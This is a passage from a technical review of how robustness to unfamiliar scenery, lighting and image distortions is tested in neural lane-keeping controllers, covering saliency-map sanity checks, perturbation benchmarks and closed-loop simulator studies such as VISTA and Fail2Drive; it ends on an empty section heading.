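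The learned connections suggest what a swap might do. In the network trained with all the lines, a line on the right of the image speeds up the right-hand wheels and pushes the robot left, while lines on the left push it right. Without the right-hand line, the leftward push would disappear and the robot should drift right. In the network trained on the dashed line alone, nothing ever appeared on the right of the image, so the connections from that side kept their starting values, which were equal for both wheels. Adding a solid line there would probably have little effect on its steering. Bing and colleagues did not test either case.

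### From cones to cylinders and solid lines

In *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation*, Salvi and Krovi (2025) tested a controller on lane markers absent from its training. Their vehicle was a Husky, a four-wheeled robot that turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. They trained the controller in a simulator on lanes between two rows of orange cones, each randomly moved up to 0.15 metres out of line. Software reduced each camera picture to a black-and-white image of the markers, and a convolutional network condensed that image to 64 numbers. They then replaced the cones with cylinders or solid lines, without retraining, and passed the pictures through an edge detector.

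The next table gives the average error in metres, grouped by the sharpness of the bend. The error is the robot's distance from a reference point on the centre line. That point depends on how far the robot has driven, so the error includes distance ahead of or behind the point as well as cross-track error.

| Curvature (1/m) | Bend radius | Cones | Cylinders | Solid lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.2 | over 5 m | 0.074 | 0.162 | 0.055 |
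| 0.2–0.4 | 2.5–5 m | 0.063 | 0.133 | 0.044 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 1.7–2.5 m | 0.080 | 0.096 | 0.052 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 1.25–1.7 m | 0.125 | 0.158 | 0.088 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 1–1.25 m | 0.072 | 0.265 | 0.060 |

In Salvi and Krovi's results, the error in the sharpest bends was 3.7 times as large with cylinders as with cones, although they write that the choice of marker made no noticeable difference. Solid lines gave errors 16% to 36% lower than those with cones, which the network had trained on. An unfamiliar marking can evidently be easier to follow than a familiar one, perhaps because a continuous line has no gaps and no random displacement.

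These figures almost certainly come from the simulator, since the physical robot averaged 0.73 metres of error even between cones. Salvi and Krovi also ran the physical robot with the new markers and report that it followed them, but give no error figures. When they removed cones from parts of the physical track, the robot's average error rose by 0.45 metres, though it kept going. A simpler controller, which steered towards the midpoint of the visible markers, followed the one remaining row.

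To explain why the network coped with new markers, Salvi and Krovi compared the condensed 64-number codes for more than 36,000 synthetic images. The codes for cylinders and lines had distributions close to those for cones. Similar distributions do not guarantee similar driving performance, however, since cylinders still produced much larger errors.

### What an edge detector removes and what it keeps

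Salvi and Krovi used the Canny edge detector, a standard method from 1986 that draws the edges in a picture as white lines on black. It usually works on a greyscale picture, which it first blurs slightly to suppress speckle. It then calculates how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel and keeps only the steepest points, which leaves thin lines. Finally, it keeps every edge above a high threshold, and keeps edges between that and a lower threshold only if they connect to a stronger edge.

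If a floor has a brightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the lane line has 140, the difference is 80. The difference is also 80 for a paler floor of 120 and a line of 200, so an edge detector draws the same edges. It ignores the direction of the change, so it also draws the same edges when the line is darker than the floor by the same amount. The edge image therefore omits colour and floor tone, as well as the reversed contrast that can mislead a network trained on one kind of road.

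Edge detection picks out a tile joint that is 80 levels darker than the tiles, or the border of a sharp shadow, just as it picks out the lane line. In the camera picture, a network might have used colour to tell blue tape from a grey joint. After edge detection both are white lines, and the network can tell them apart only by shape and position.

Edge detection doesn't remove all effects of lighting either. If the lamps dim by half, the floor falls to 30 and the line to 70, so the jump between them shrinks to 40. With fixed thresholds of, say, 45 and 75, the detector finds the line under full light but misses it under the dimmed lamps. A detector that uses only greyscale misses a yellow line on a floor of equal brightness in any light.

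Edge detection also preserves shape, which may be why the cylinders caused trouble, because their upright sides leave different edges from the sloping sides of a cone. A change in image processing may also be part of the explanation, since Salvi and Krovi describe the training images as marker images and mention edge detection only for the new markers.

### Saliency maps in summer and winter

Changing the season alters the background and the lane markings together. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026) compared nine recurrent networks, which carry information from one frame to the next. Each had 19 neurons and received image features from a convolutional network. Several were "liquid" networks, whose neurons respond faster or slower depending on their input, a design its developers promote partly for its robustness.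 The researchers trained all nine on human driving and tested them in VISTA on one-kilometre drives in summer and winter.

They drew saliency maps with VisualBackprop, the method the NVIDIA team had used on PilotNet. In summer, the bright regions were mainly on the road for most of the networks. In winter, they generally moved towards the roadside. Three widely used types of recurrent network highlighted irrelevant areas off the road, while the bright regions for the liquid networks with two adjustable time constants stayed closer to the road's outline.

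The training data included both seasons, so the move to the roadside may not be a response to unfamiliar scenery. Snow may hide the road's markings and leave its edges as the best guide, which would make steering by the roadside sensible. The published maps also show only one picture per season, with no measurement of how much of the highlighting fell on the road.

Farsang and Grosu also measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the steering, on a scale from 0 to 1. From summer to winter, the average fell for five of the nine network types and rose for the other four. In the liquid type the researchers favour, it rose from 0.645 to 0.766. The link between neuron activity and steering therefore didn't generally weaken, even though the maps moved.

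A further test compared the maps before and after random noise was added to the camera images. The maps of the liquid networks with two time constants changed least. However, a stable map is reassuring only if it was right to begin with, because a network that always steers by a fence could also have a very stable map.

### Why a map that looks right is not proof

Most saliency methods work with gradients instead of multiplying activations. The simplest calculates

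E(x) = ∂f/∂x,

the amount by which the output f would change if each pixel of image x became slightly brighter. For a lane-keeping controller, f is the steering command. Integrated gradients averages this over a series of images that fade in from black, and multiplies the result by the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while it calculates the gradient backwards through the layers, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, then adds them into a coarse heatmap.

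Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the maps after each step. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that they could only memorise the answers, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

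Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, as they should. Guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original almost at once, but the outline of a bird in the test picture was still visible after the researchers had randomised several layers. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the map from the randomised network.

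Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. They used a one-layer convolutional network to show why. In an even area of the picture, neighbouring units switch on or off in the same pattern, so all pixels there get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the weights are.

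This is a particular problem for lane keeping because a lane line is a long, high-contrast edge. A map that only traces edges will highlight it even if the network steers by the wall behind it. Another weakness of VisualBackprop is that it uses only the convolutional layers and ignores PilotNet's three fully connected layers, which turn the convolutional output into steering. Randomising those three layers would make the car steer nonsensically but leave the map unchanged. The PilotNet map therefore shows which regions produced strong activations, and the evidence that those regions controlled the steering comes from the shifting experiment.

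*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges part of this criticism and argues that the outcome of the random-weight test depends on the pictures and the task. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The researchers instead built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the right object and its map differed visibly from that of a random network. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) still describes guided backpropagation as independent of the weights and the training data.

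Researchers have since applied the random-weight test to other kinds of network, including object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) and an image-classifying transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses the image. A stricter check for lane keeping, based on the multi-object design, would be to train one network on pictures where only the lane line predicts the steering and another on pictures where only the kerb does, then see whether the two networks can be told apart by their maps on pictures that contain both.

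An accurate map of which parts of the image a controller uses can still mislead someone who expects it to highlight the lane. In the noisy racing game, the retrained controllers selected only background patches, but they got around the track because the gaps between those patches showed where the road was.

### Finding the cause by changing one thing

If only the background changes and the track, car and network stay the same, any consistent drop in performance must come from the background. A saliency map alone can't establish that. But the experiment doesn't show why the change hurt performance. The network may have used the old scenery as a shortcut feature, or the new scenery may have kept the network from responding to the lane, as the noise did in CarRacing.

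A change that has no effect is harder to interpret. Suppose a network can steer by either the lane line or the kerb. Removing just one does no harm, because the network can still steer by the other. Testing each removal separately would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though the car would leave the road if both disappeared. Experimenters can catch this by also removing both together.

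Most of these experiments used scenes much simpler than a real room or road. CarRacing has flat colours and a view from above, and Bing and colleagues' robot drove on a bare simulated course. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes did not alter the appearance of the important objects and suited a controller that selects patches. The PilotNet experiment used real road pictures, but it was an open-loop test, so it did not show where the car would have gone if steered from the altered pictures.

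The experiments also tested few networks. Tang and colleagues ran each condition 100 times, which makes the averages fairly precise. For the PPO network with shifted colours, the standard error is about 46 points, far smaller than the 360-point drop. But those runs all used one trained network on different tracks. Another PPO network, trained on the same game from different random starting weights, might have learned other cues and lost far more or far fewer points when the colours changed.

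## Tests that distort the camera image

An image perturbation is an artificial change to the camera image, such as blur, added fog or altered contrast. Testers use perturbations to see how well a lane-keeping controller steers on unfamiliar images, without waiting for bad weather or building a new scene. They pick a perturbation that shouldn't change the correct steering, apply it at several strengths, and count how often the controller fails.

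In an open-loop test, the check for an image x and a distortion τ is

|f(τ(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε,

where f is the network's steering output and ε is the largest change the tester will accept. In a closed-loop test, software distorts every frame while the network drives, and the tester counts the runs in which the car leaves the road.

The open-loop check needs no record of the correct steering, so it works on any road video. However, it can't detect a mistake that the network makes on both images, so a network that always steered straight ahead would pass.

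### Checking steering when nobody recorded the right answer

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained three variants of DAVE-2 on the same road footage and altered images step by step until one variant disagreed with the others. One type of alteration imitated a change in light by adding the same amount to every pixel or subtracting it. From 2,000 starting images, they found between 1,720 and 1,930 that caused a disagreement, depending on the variant under test. In one example, slightly darkening an image made a network steer right, into a guard rail, instead of left. Because the search was designed to find disagreements, these numbers don't measure how often the networks fail in dim light. Networks trained on the same footage may also share a mistake, which comparing them can't reveal.

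*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) instead assumed that the human steering recorded for an image was still roughly right after the image was distorted. It counted an error when the squared difference between the network's steering and the human steering was more than λ times the network's mean squared error on undistorted images. The number of errors depended heavily on λ. With added rain, three networks together made 6,133 errors at λ = 1 but only 63 at λ = 10. The lighting tests only brightened images, by adding 10 to 100 to the pixel values or multiplying them by 1.2 to 3.

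In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that DeepTest's fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain like lines drawn on top. They instead used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They trained it on YouTube videos of heavy snow and rain, used it to add snow or rain to sunny highway footage, and counted the frames where this changed the predicted steering by more than a set angle.

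In the rain images, one network's steering changed by more than 10 degrees on 656 frames, and by more than 40 degrees on none. For another network, Autumn, the number of frames over the limit was 5,279 at every limit from 10 to 40 degrees. The constant count may reflect a problem with the input rather than a reaction to rain. Autumn calculates the motion between successive frames, and a generator that repaints each frame separately can introduce false motion.

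### Thirty-two distortions in two simulators

These three projects tested networks on fixed images. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested the network while it was driving. They found 38 types of perturbation in the literature. They dropped shearing, rotation, reflection and two methods based on generative models because these often produced invalid driving images. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame, and a simulator running at 30 frames a second allows only 33.3. That left 32 types, each at five strengths.

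They trained one DAVE-2 network in the Udacity simulator and another in the Donkey Car simulator, both on human driving. Both networks controlled speed as well as steering. Without distortion, each completed all ten test roads, which ranged from straight to winding. They then tested each distortion at five strengths on every road, for a total of 50 runs per simulator. A run failed if the car left the road or took longer than 200 seconds. The table shows some of the results.

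| Distortion | Udacity: success | Udacity: runs off the road | Donkey Car: success | Donkey Car: runs off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 92% | 3 | 96% | 2 |
| Contrast | 90% | 4 | 52% | 17 |
| Snow | 30% | 35 | 96% | 2 |
| Fog | 54% | 23 | 90% | 5 |
| False colour | 24% | 38 | 82% | 5 |
| Greyscale | 66% | 13 | 88% | 6 |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 11 | 46% | 0 |
| JPEG compression | 66% | 1 | 98% | 1 |
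| Shifted image | 20% | 29 | 64% | 18 |

Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulators' physics explains why Udacity had more failures. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car converts commands directly into movement. This difference could make steering errors more likely to cause failures in one simulator than in the other, but it doesn't easily explain why changing the contrast did far more harm in Donkey Car. The two networks learned from different graphics, so they may depend on different image features. With only one trained network per simulator, the results can't separate the effects of graphics, physics and chance in training.

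Success rates also combine steering failures with speed failures. In Donkey Car, increased saturation had one of the lowest success rates, but the car never left the road, and all 27 failures were runs that took too long.

Other distortions apparently made the network drive faster. All 50 Udacity runs with Poisson noise, a type of graininess, succeeded, taking an average of 50 seconds, compared with 97 seconds without the noise. The successful runs in snow averaged 33 seconds. They may have been on the easier roads, but some of the 35 departures in snow could still have come from taking bends too fast.

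How much a distortion harms one kind of driving network doesn't predict how much it harms another either. The same benchmark included an open-loop test of a network that labels each pixel as road, vehicle and so on. Scattered bright and dark pixels cut its accuracy score from 0.66 to 0.41, but the lane-keeping networks completed 96% and 100% of their runs with this distortion. Changing the contrast made nearly half the Donkey Car runs fail but left the labelling score at 0.66.

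### Is such a controller robust to light?

The Donkey Car network seems less robust to changes in contrast, which caused 24 failures in Donkey Car and five in Udacity. The brightness test alone would suggest that both networks are robust to changes in light. The difference between 92% and 96% in that test is only two runs and could easily be chance.

A real lamp usually changes brightness and contrast together. In DeepTest, a brightness change adds a constant to the pixel values, and a contrast change multiplies them by a factor. In the edge-detector example, the floor is at 60 and the lane line at 140. Adding 40 gives 100 and 180, which leaves the difference at 80, while multiplying by 1.5 gives 90 and 210, a difference of 120. A dimmer lamp reduces both the overall brightness and the difference, so a network could pass the additive test at every strength and still lose the line under a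 weaker lamp.

None of the 32 distortions adds a realistic shadow or reflection to the floor, although shadows and reflections caused the model car in Guiyang to fail. The results therefore support claims about a particular network, type of change and range of strengths, but not a general claim that a controller is robust to changes in light.

### Retraining on distorted images

In a second experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a new DAVE-2 network in Udacity to copy a program that steered along known points on the road. The network then drove on two new, randomly generated roads while software distorted its camera images and the program recorded the correct commands for every position the car reached. They trained the network for one more pass on these recordings, then compared it with the version from before this extra training on other roads, in weather and light produced by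 the simulator itself.

The paper reports 15 test roads, but the failure counts fit only 14. For example, the original network failed on five roads in clear conditions and had a success rate of 64%, which matches 9 out of 14. The table converts the other results the same way.

| Condition | Roads completed before retraining (of 14) | Roads completed after retraining (of 14) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
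| Clear | 9 | 11 | 64% → 78% |
| Fog | 2 | 8 | 14% → 57% |
| Rain | 6 | 11 | 42% → 78% |
| Snow | 5 | 11 | 35% → 78% |
| Dawn | 8 | 9 | 57% → 64% |
| Moonshine | 3 | 11 | 21% → 78% |
| Starry | 3 | 11 | 21% → 78% |
| Dark/overcast | 7 | 12 | 50% → 85% |

For dark/overcast conditions, the paper gives the original success rate as 5%. It also lists seven failures, which would make the rate 50%, so the 5 is probably a misprint. The paper's largest claimed improvement, 80 percentage points, depends on the 5% figure. If the rate was 50%, the largest gains were eight roads each, in the moonshine and starry conditions.

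The distorted images may not account for all of the improvement. Retraining also added two new roads, which could explain why the network improved in clear conditions. The way the data was collected also helped, because the network's mistakes took the car off its ideal path and the program supplied the correct steering from there. This is essentially one round of DAgger, which teaches recovery in any weather.

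After retraining, the controller succeeded on two more roads in clear conditions, five more in rain and six more in fog. If the new training roads and recovery examples helped equally in every condition, they would account for about two of the extra successes each time, and the distorted images would account for the rest. This split is uncertain because practice at recovering probably helps most in conditions that make the car drift most. Retraining a second copy of the controller on the same two roads without distortion would have tested the split directly.

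A study on a full-size car gives better evidence that the distorted images themselves help. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) added distorted copies of existing recordings to the training data without adding roads. The retrained network completed every run in conditions where the original mostly failed.

In the Udacity experiment, retraining also made the car weave more in seven of the eight conditions. The jitter score, which measures how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, rose from 2.3% to 5.2% in clear conditions. The score includes only successful runs, so part of the rise could come from harder roads that the original network failed to complete.

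### When a distorted image is a fair test

A failure is informative only if the correct steering hasn't changed and the image still shows enough of the lane to steer by. Lambertenghi and colleagues set the strengths by eye, increasing each distortion until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. Level 3 fog and level 3 blur were therefore not matched by any measure of difficulty, and the ranking of the distortions depends partly on where each scale ends. Understanding a scene is also a looser standard than locating the lane to within a few centimetres.

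The shifted images are the clearest case in which the correct steering may change. Suppose a camera covers 60 degrees and its image is 320 pixels wide. Moving the image sideways by 32 pixels is then almost the same as turning the camera by 0.115 radians, or 6.6 degrees. The example car from the steering model, with k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.73, would correct for this apparent heading error and settle at

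0.73 × 0.115 / 0.1 ≈ 0.84 metres

from the lane centre, almost on the line. Its network would be reading the lane correctly from a misleading image. This distortion caused more failures than any other in Udacity, but they may say little about the network's response to unfamiliar scenery. Enlarging or shrinking the image, which the benchmark also kept, can cause similar trouble because it changes the apparent position of the lane.

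Tian and colleagues recognised that large rotations change the correct steering. They kept a simple distortion at a given strength only if the network's average error on the distorted images stayed close to its error on the originals. This rule excludes large rotations, but it would also exclude a contrast change that made the network steer badly on almost every image, which is the kind of fault a tester wants to find. They also checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them to be false alarms, where the steering was safe.

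Fog raises a different problem because its effect depends on distance. In a standard model, the camera records

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance and β the fog's density. If β is 0.03 per metre, a lane line 5 metres away keeps 86% of its contrast with the road, and one 40 metres away keeps 30%. A uniform overlay that halves contrast everywhere is harsher than this fog near the car and milder in the distance. A network that steers by nearby lines could fail with the overlay and cope with the fog, while one that depends on seeing a bend early could do the reverse.

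The fog distortion in the 2025 benchmark lowers the image's contrast and saturation. In the first experiment, the success rate in Udacity was 54% with the fog distortion and 30% with the snow distortion. In the simulator's own weather, it was 14% in fog and 35% in snow before retraining. The networks, roads and strengths all differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a ranking from overlays may not hold even for weather inside the same simulator.

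### Scenery painted by diffusion models

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to change scenes in Udacity more realistically, in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided here by a text description.

They compared three ways of using such models. Instruction editing changes the whole image in response to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the pixels that the simulator marks as road and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement adds a step that reworks the whole image, guided by the edges in the original, so that the road and its surroundings match better.

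To catch images in which the road had changed shape, software compared the road areas that a separate network had marked before and after the change. It discarded the image if the two areas scored below 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Baresi and colleagues also asked people whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of images, and at least two-thirds of them gave the same answer for 87 pairs. The software had accepted 51 of those pairs, and people judged that the road had changed in three of them, or 6%. The paper's figure of 3% is those three as a share of all 87 pairs. The software was also strict, since people thought the road was unchanged in 16 of the 36 pairs it had rejected.

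The researchers left out snow and rain because a slippery road can require different steering even when its shape stays the same. That objection applies to DeepRoad, which relied on the assumption that steering should stay almost the same in heavy snow.

The diffusion models took about 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, so Baresi and colleagues trained smaller generators to imitate them. These took about 12 milliseconds per image and produced scenery that was more consistent from frame to frame. They then tested four lane-keeping networks in nine types of scenery with each of the three methods, for a total of 108 simulations. They grouped the scenery by how much its images differed from the training images. They measured this difference as the error a network made in reproducing the new images after being trained to reproduce the training images. The table shows the number of collisions and lane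 departures across all four networks.

| Method | Images rejected | Sunny, summer, afternoon | Autumn, desert, winter | Dust storm, forest, night | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The networks failed 600 times in the new scenery, compared with 31 times in the weather and times of day built into Udacity. Baresi and colleagues describe this as 20 times as many failures, but the simulator has only a few built-in conditions, so the new scenery probably gave the networks many more chances to fail. More than two-thirds of the 600 failures came from instruction editing, whose images people rated as the least realistic.

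Inpainting gives the most relevant evidence about backgrounds because it was designed to leave the road unchanged. The 97 failures it caused suggest that new surroundings can make these networks steer out of their lane even when the road looks much the same. However, the faster generator redraws the whole frame and may alter the road slightly. Keeping the original road also creates odd combinations, such as a daylit road in a night-time landscape.

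Baresi and colleagues then retrained the networks on a mixture of the original and generated images. In the simulator's own conditions, failures fell by an average of 35.2%, and by as much as 81.7% in fog. They don't report a comparison with networks given the same extra training on only the original images.

### Moving raindrops and automatic searches

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a larger testing tool developed from the 2025 benchmark's software. The tool works with CARLA as well as Udacity and Donkey Car, and includes effects that persist from one frame to the next. Some are video clips of rain, snow or smoke, filmed against a green screen and laid over the camera image. Others imitate drops or snowflakes that land on the lens and slowly drift across it.

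Steering errors that reverse at every frame barely move the car, but a lasting error can carry it out of its lane. If software draws new noise for every frame, many of the steering errors may cancel. That would fit the 2025 results, in which four types of random noise left success rates between 86% and 100% in both simulators. A drop that stays in one place for several seconds could pull the steering to one side long enough for the car to leave its lane.

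The tool can also use a Grad-CAM saliency map to distort only the pixels that seem most important to the network, only those that seem least important, or randomly chosen pixels for comparison. This could help check the map. If blurring the supposedly unimportant pixels changes the steering substantially, the network uses something the map doesn't highlight.

Leonhard and colleagues also set the strengths of the still-image distortions by eye, but they used three assessors, who independently judged whether a person could infer a suitable driving action from the distorted image. The strength of a video overlay is its opacity, which ranges from 20% to 100%.

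Testing every combination of road, distortion and strength would take too long, so the tool can search for failures automatically. It runs a batch of simulated drives, keeps the most promising combinations and varies them for the next batch. The search relies on a single ranking of the distortions by harmfulness, which the developers based on 2,450 combinations of distortion, strength and road in Udacity and Donkey Car.

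The search uses a single order of distortions, but snow makes 70% of runs fail in one simulator and 4% in the other, so the search may spend its time on the wrong distortions when someone tests a new network. It is also designed to find as many failures as it can, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often the controller would fail in ordinary use.

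## Closed-loop tests that vary one condition at a time

To find out how a controller drives at night or on city streets, testers have to change the driving conditions one at a time and let it steer, because image distortions change only the camera picture.

### Designing the comparison

A tester first lists the conditions that might matter, called factors, and the values each can take. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, used five factors to test simulated full-size cars: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather (dry, rain or snow), the time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). That gives 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. If the training data covers only dry rural roads on summer days with other cars around, 8 combinations differ from it in one factor, 24 in two and 34 in three. For a model car indoors, the factors might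 be the floor, the lamps, the tape and the background.

Everything except the condition being tested should stay the same, including the route, the starting position and the trained network. The surest way to achieve this is to pair each run under the changed condition with an unchanged run on the same route and with the same random seed, the number that fixes a simulator's random choices. Otherwise, steering errors caused by a sharp bend that appears only in the changed runs could be mistaken for an effect of the light. A physical car has no seed, but a tester can alternate runs under the old lamp and the new one so that a draining battery affects both about equally.

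Testers should also avoid using results from the test conditions to choose the network. Suppose ten networks would each complete 60% of all possible runs, and a tester gives each one 100 runs. The best of the ten will score about 67.5% on average, by luck alone. The tester should therefore choose a network using recordings from the training condition that were held out from training, before testing it under the changed conditions.

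*See Less, Drive Better* compares nine versions of a controller in 14 changed conditions and highlights the best one, which averaged 90.4%, 6.2 points more than an earlier system. The average across all nine versions was 87.7%, a gain of 3.5 points. Eight of the nine beat the earlier system, so the improvement is probably real, but the 6.2-point gain is partly due to choosing the best version by its scores on the same test.

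### Matched routes in Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* has 100 pairs of routes, with an average length of 219 metres. The altered route in each pair keeps the same traffic and adds one change from 17 new kinds of scenario, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. The researchers ran seven trained driving systems with three seeds each. The average success rate fell from 63.0% on the unaltered routes to 48.0% on the altered ones. The reported drop of 22.8% is the average of each system's relative loss.

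A program that follows hand-written rules and reads the position of every object directly from the simulator completed 97.0% of the unaltered routes and 95.3% of the altered ones, so the altered routes were not simply much harder to drive.

The benchmark tests driving in traffic as well as lane keeping, and many of its scenarios require the car to brake or go around something. The scenarios closest to pure lane keeping add something the car should ignore, such as roadworks in the next lane or a crowd on the pavement. These reduced performance the least of the four groups of scenarios, although two systems drove about 10% slower. At the other extreme, the four best systems fell from near-perfect scores to zero when there was a wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road.

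### How VISTA reuses recorded drives

CARLA builds its scenes from 3D models, so a tester can swap one object without changing the rest. VISTA starts from real video, which looks more realistic but is harder to change.

Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, describe how it works. VISTA calculates where the latest command has taken the virtual car and finds the recorded frame nearest to that position. A neural network estimates how far away each pixel is. VISTA then places the pixels in three dimensions, moves the viewpoint to the virtual car and projects them back into a flat picture. If the viewpoint moves sideways by s metres, a point z metres ahead shifts across the image by

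Δu = f s / z,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 200, moving one metre shifts a lane line 5 metres ahead by 40 pixels and a tree 40 metres ahead by 5. If the network puts the line at 6.25 metres, it shifts by only 32 pixels, and the car appears to have moved 0.8 metres instead of 1.

The method works only near the recorded path. The 2020 version allowed shifts of up to 1.5 metres and rotations of up to 15 degrees, and it filled in missing pixels from their neighbours. In *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023), a controller learned to use the black pixels that appear when the virtual car is far from the lane centre. This cue is absent on real roads, so a network that relies on it may recover better in VISTA than in a real car.

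VISTA adds other road users as 3D models. In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021) lit the added cars with the average colour of the scene and a distant light shining from the camera's direction, then adjusted the colours so the cars blended in. The light on these cars may therefore not match the real sun in the video.

More importantly for a test that varies one factor at a time, this method can't turn a summer road into the same road in snow or at night. Each condition needs its own recording, which was about an hour long in the 2020 work, so a change from day to night may also bring different bends or lane markings. Testers can compare two networks on exactly the same route, but they can compare two conditions that way only if someone has driven the same road in both.

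*VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reported results for each condition. One camera-based network learned to copy human steering. Another learned from a program that had access to the car's exact position and supplied the correct steering, including when the car was off-centre. The study counted a crash when the car strayed more than 2 metres from the human driver's path.

| Condition | Copied human: mean deviation (m) | Copied human: crash rate | Guided by program: mean deviation (m) | Guided by program: crash rate |
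|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.283 | 8.0% | 0.102 | 0.2% |
| Night | 0.165 | 0.8% | 0.068 | 0.0% |
| Sun | 0.289 | 9.0% | 0.120 | 0.2% |
| Rain | 0.425 | 1.0% | 0.101 | 0.6% |
| Urban | 0.285 | 14.6% | 0.120 | 0.4% |
| Rural | 0.191 | 9.4% | 0.226 | 0.0% |

The network that copied human steering crashed ten times as often by day as at night, but this doesn't mean that darkness helps. The night roads may have been easier, and night may have been familiar, since the recordings covered all six conditions and Amini and colleagues don't describe keeping any of them out of training. The table is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions, but it does show how much recovery practice helps. Open-loop results were again misleading. In sunshine, the guided network's open-loop error was 44 times that of the copying network, yet the guided network crashed far less often.

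### Five factors and up to three changes

Mallak and Maalouf used VISTA to test networks outside their training conditions. They trained the main group of networks on 14 recorded drives on dry rural roads on summer days, with other cars present, then tested them in that condition and in 15 others. Five of the 15 differed from the training condition in one factor, seven in two factors, and three in three factors.

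Each condition had 100 episodes of up to 200 simulator steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 frames a second. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car would travel about 56 metres in that time. An episode ended early if the car left its lane or hit something, so the scores, like those in Fail2Drive, cover more than lane keeping.

The simplest network, made only of fully connected layers, averaged 36.9% across the 15 changed conditions. The other networks included a convolutional network, a transformer (which divides the image into patches and combines information across them), and versions of both that received 16 frames at a time. Three more transformers used frozen pretrained features, which are the outputs of a large vision network trained on other data and left unchanged while the small steering network learned. These features came from DINO, trained on unlabeled images; CLIP, trained to match images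 with captions; and BLIP-2, which links images to a language model.

| Network | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Average of 15 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% |
| Transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% |
| Recurrent convolutional, 16 frames | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Transformer, 16 frames | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 49.2% |
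| Transformer with DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% |

The pretrained features made the largest difference, adding 27 to 31 points to the transformer's average, but they also slowed it down. The plain transformer took 16.8 milliseconds per image, the DINO version about 40 and the CLIP version about 67. The BLIP-2 version took 2.36 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels almost 24 metres. A simulator can be paused while the network computes, so the BLIP-2 version's score doesn't show that it could keep a real car in its lane.

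Mallak and Maalouf describe the 16-frame networks as more resilient to the first change, but both had low scores in their training condition: 61% for the transformer and 59% for the recurrent network. The 16-frame transformer lost only half a percentage point after the change. The single-frame transformer fell from 100% to 63.3%, but still scored higher than both 16-frame networks. A small drop is evidence of robustness only if the starting score is good, because a controller that already fails often on familiar roads has less room to get worse.

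The researchers also write that networks with pretrained features stay above roughly 85% under two or three changes. That is true for three changes, but with two, the DINO version scored 81.9% and the CLIP version 84.8%. Averages also hide low scores in individual conditions. The BLIP-2 network scored only 60.6% on urban roads in dry daylight, which differ from its training data by one change, but 99.1% on snowy rural roads in winter, which differ by two. The number of changed factors is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a condition will be.

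### What each change cost

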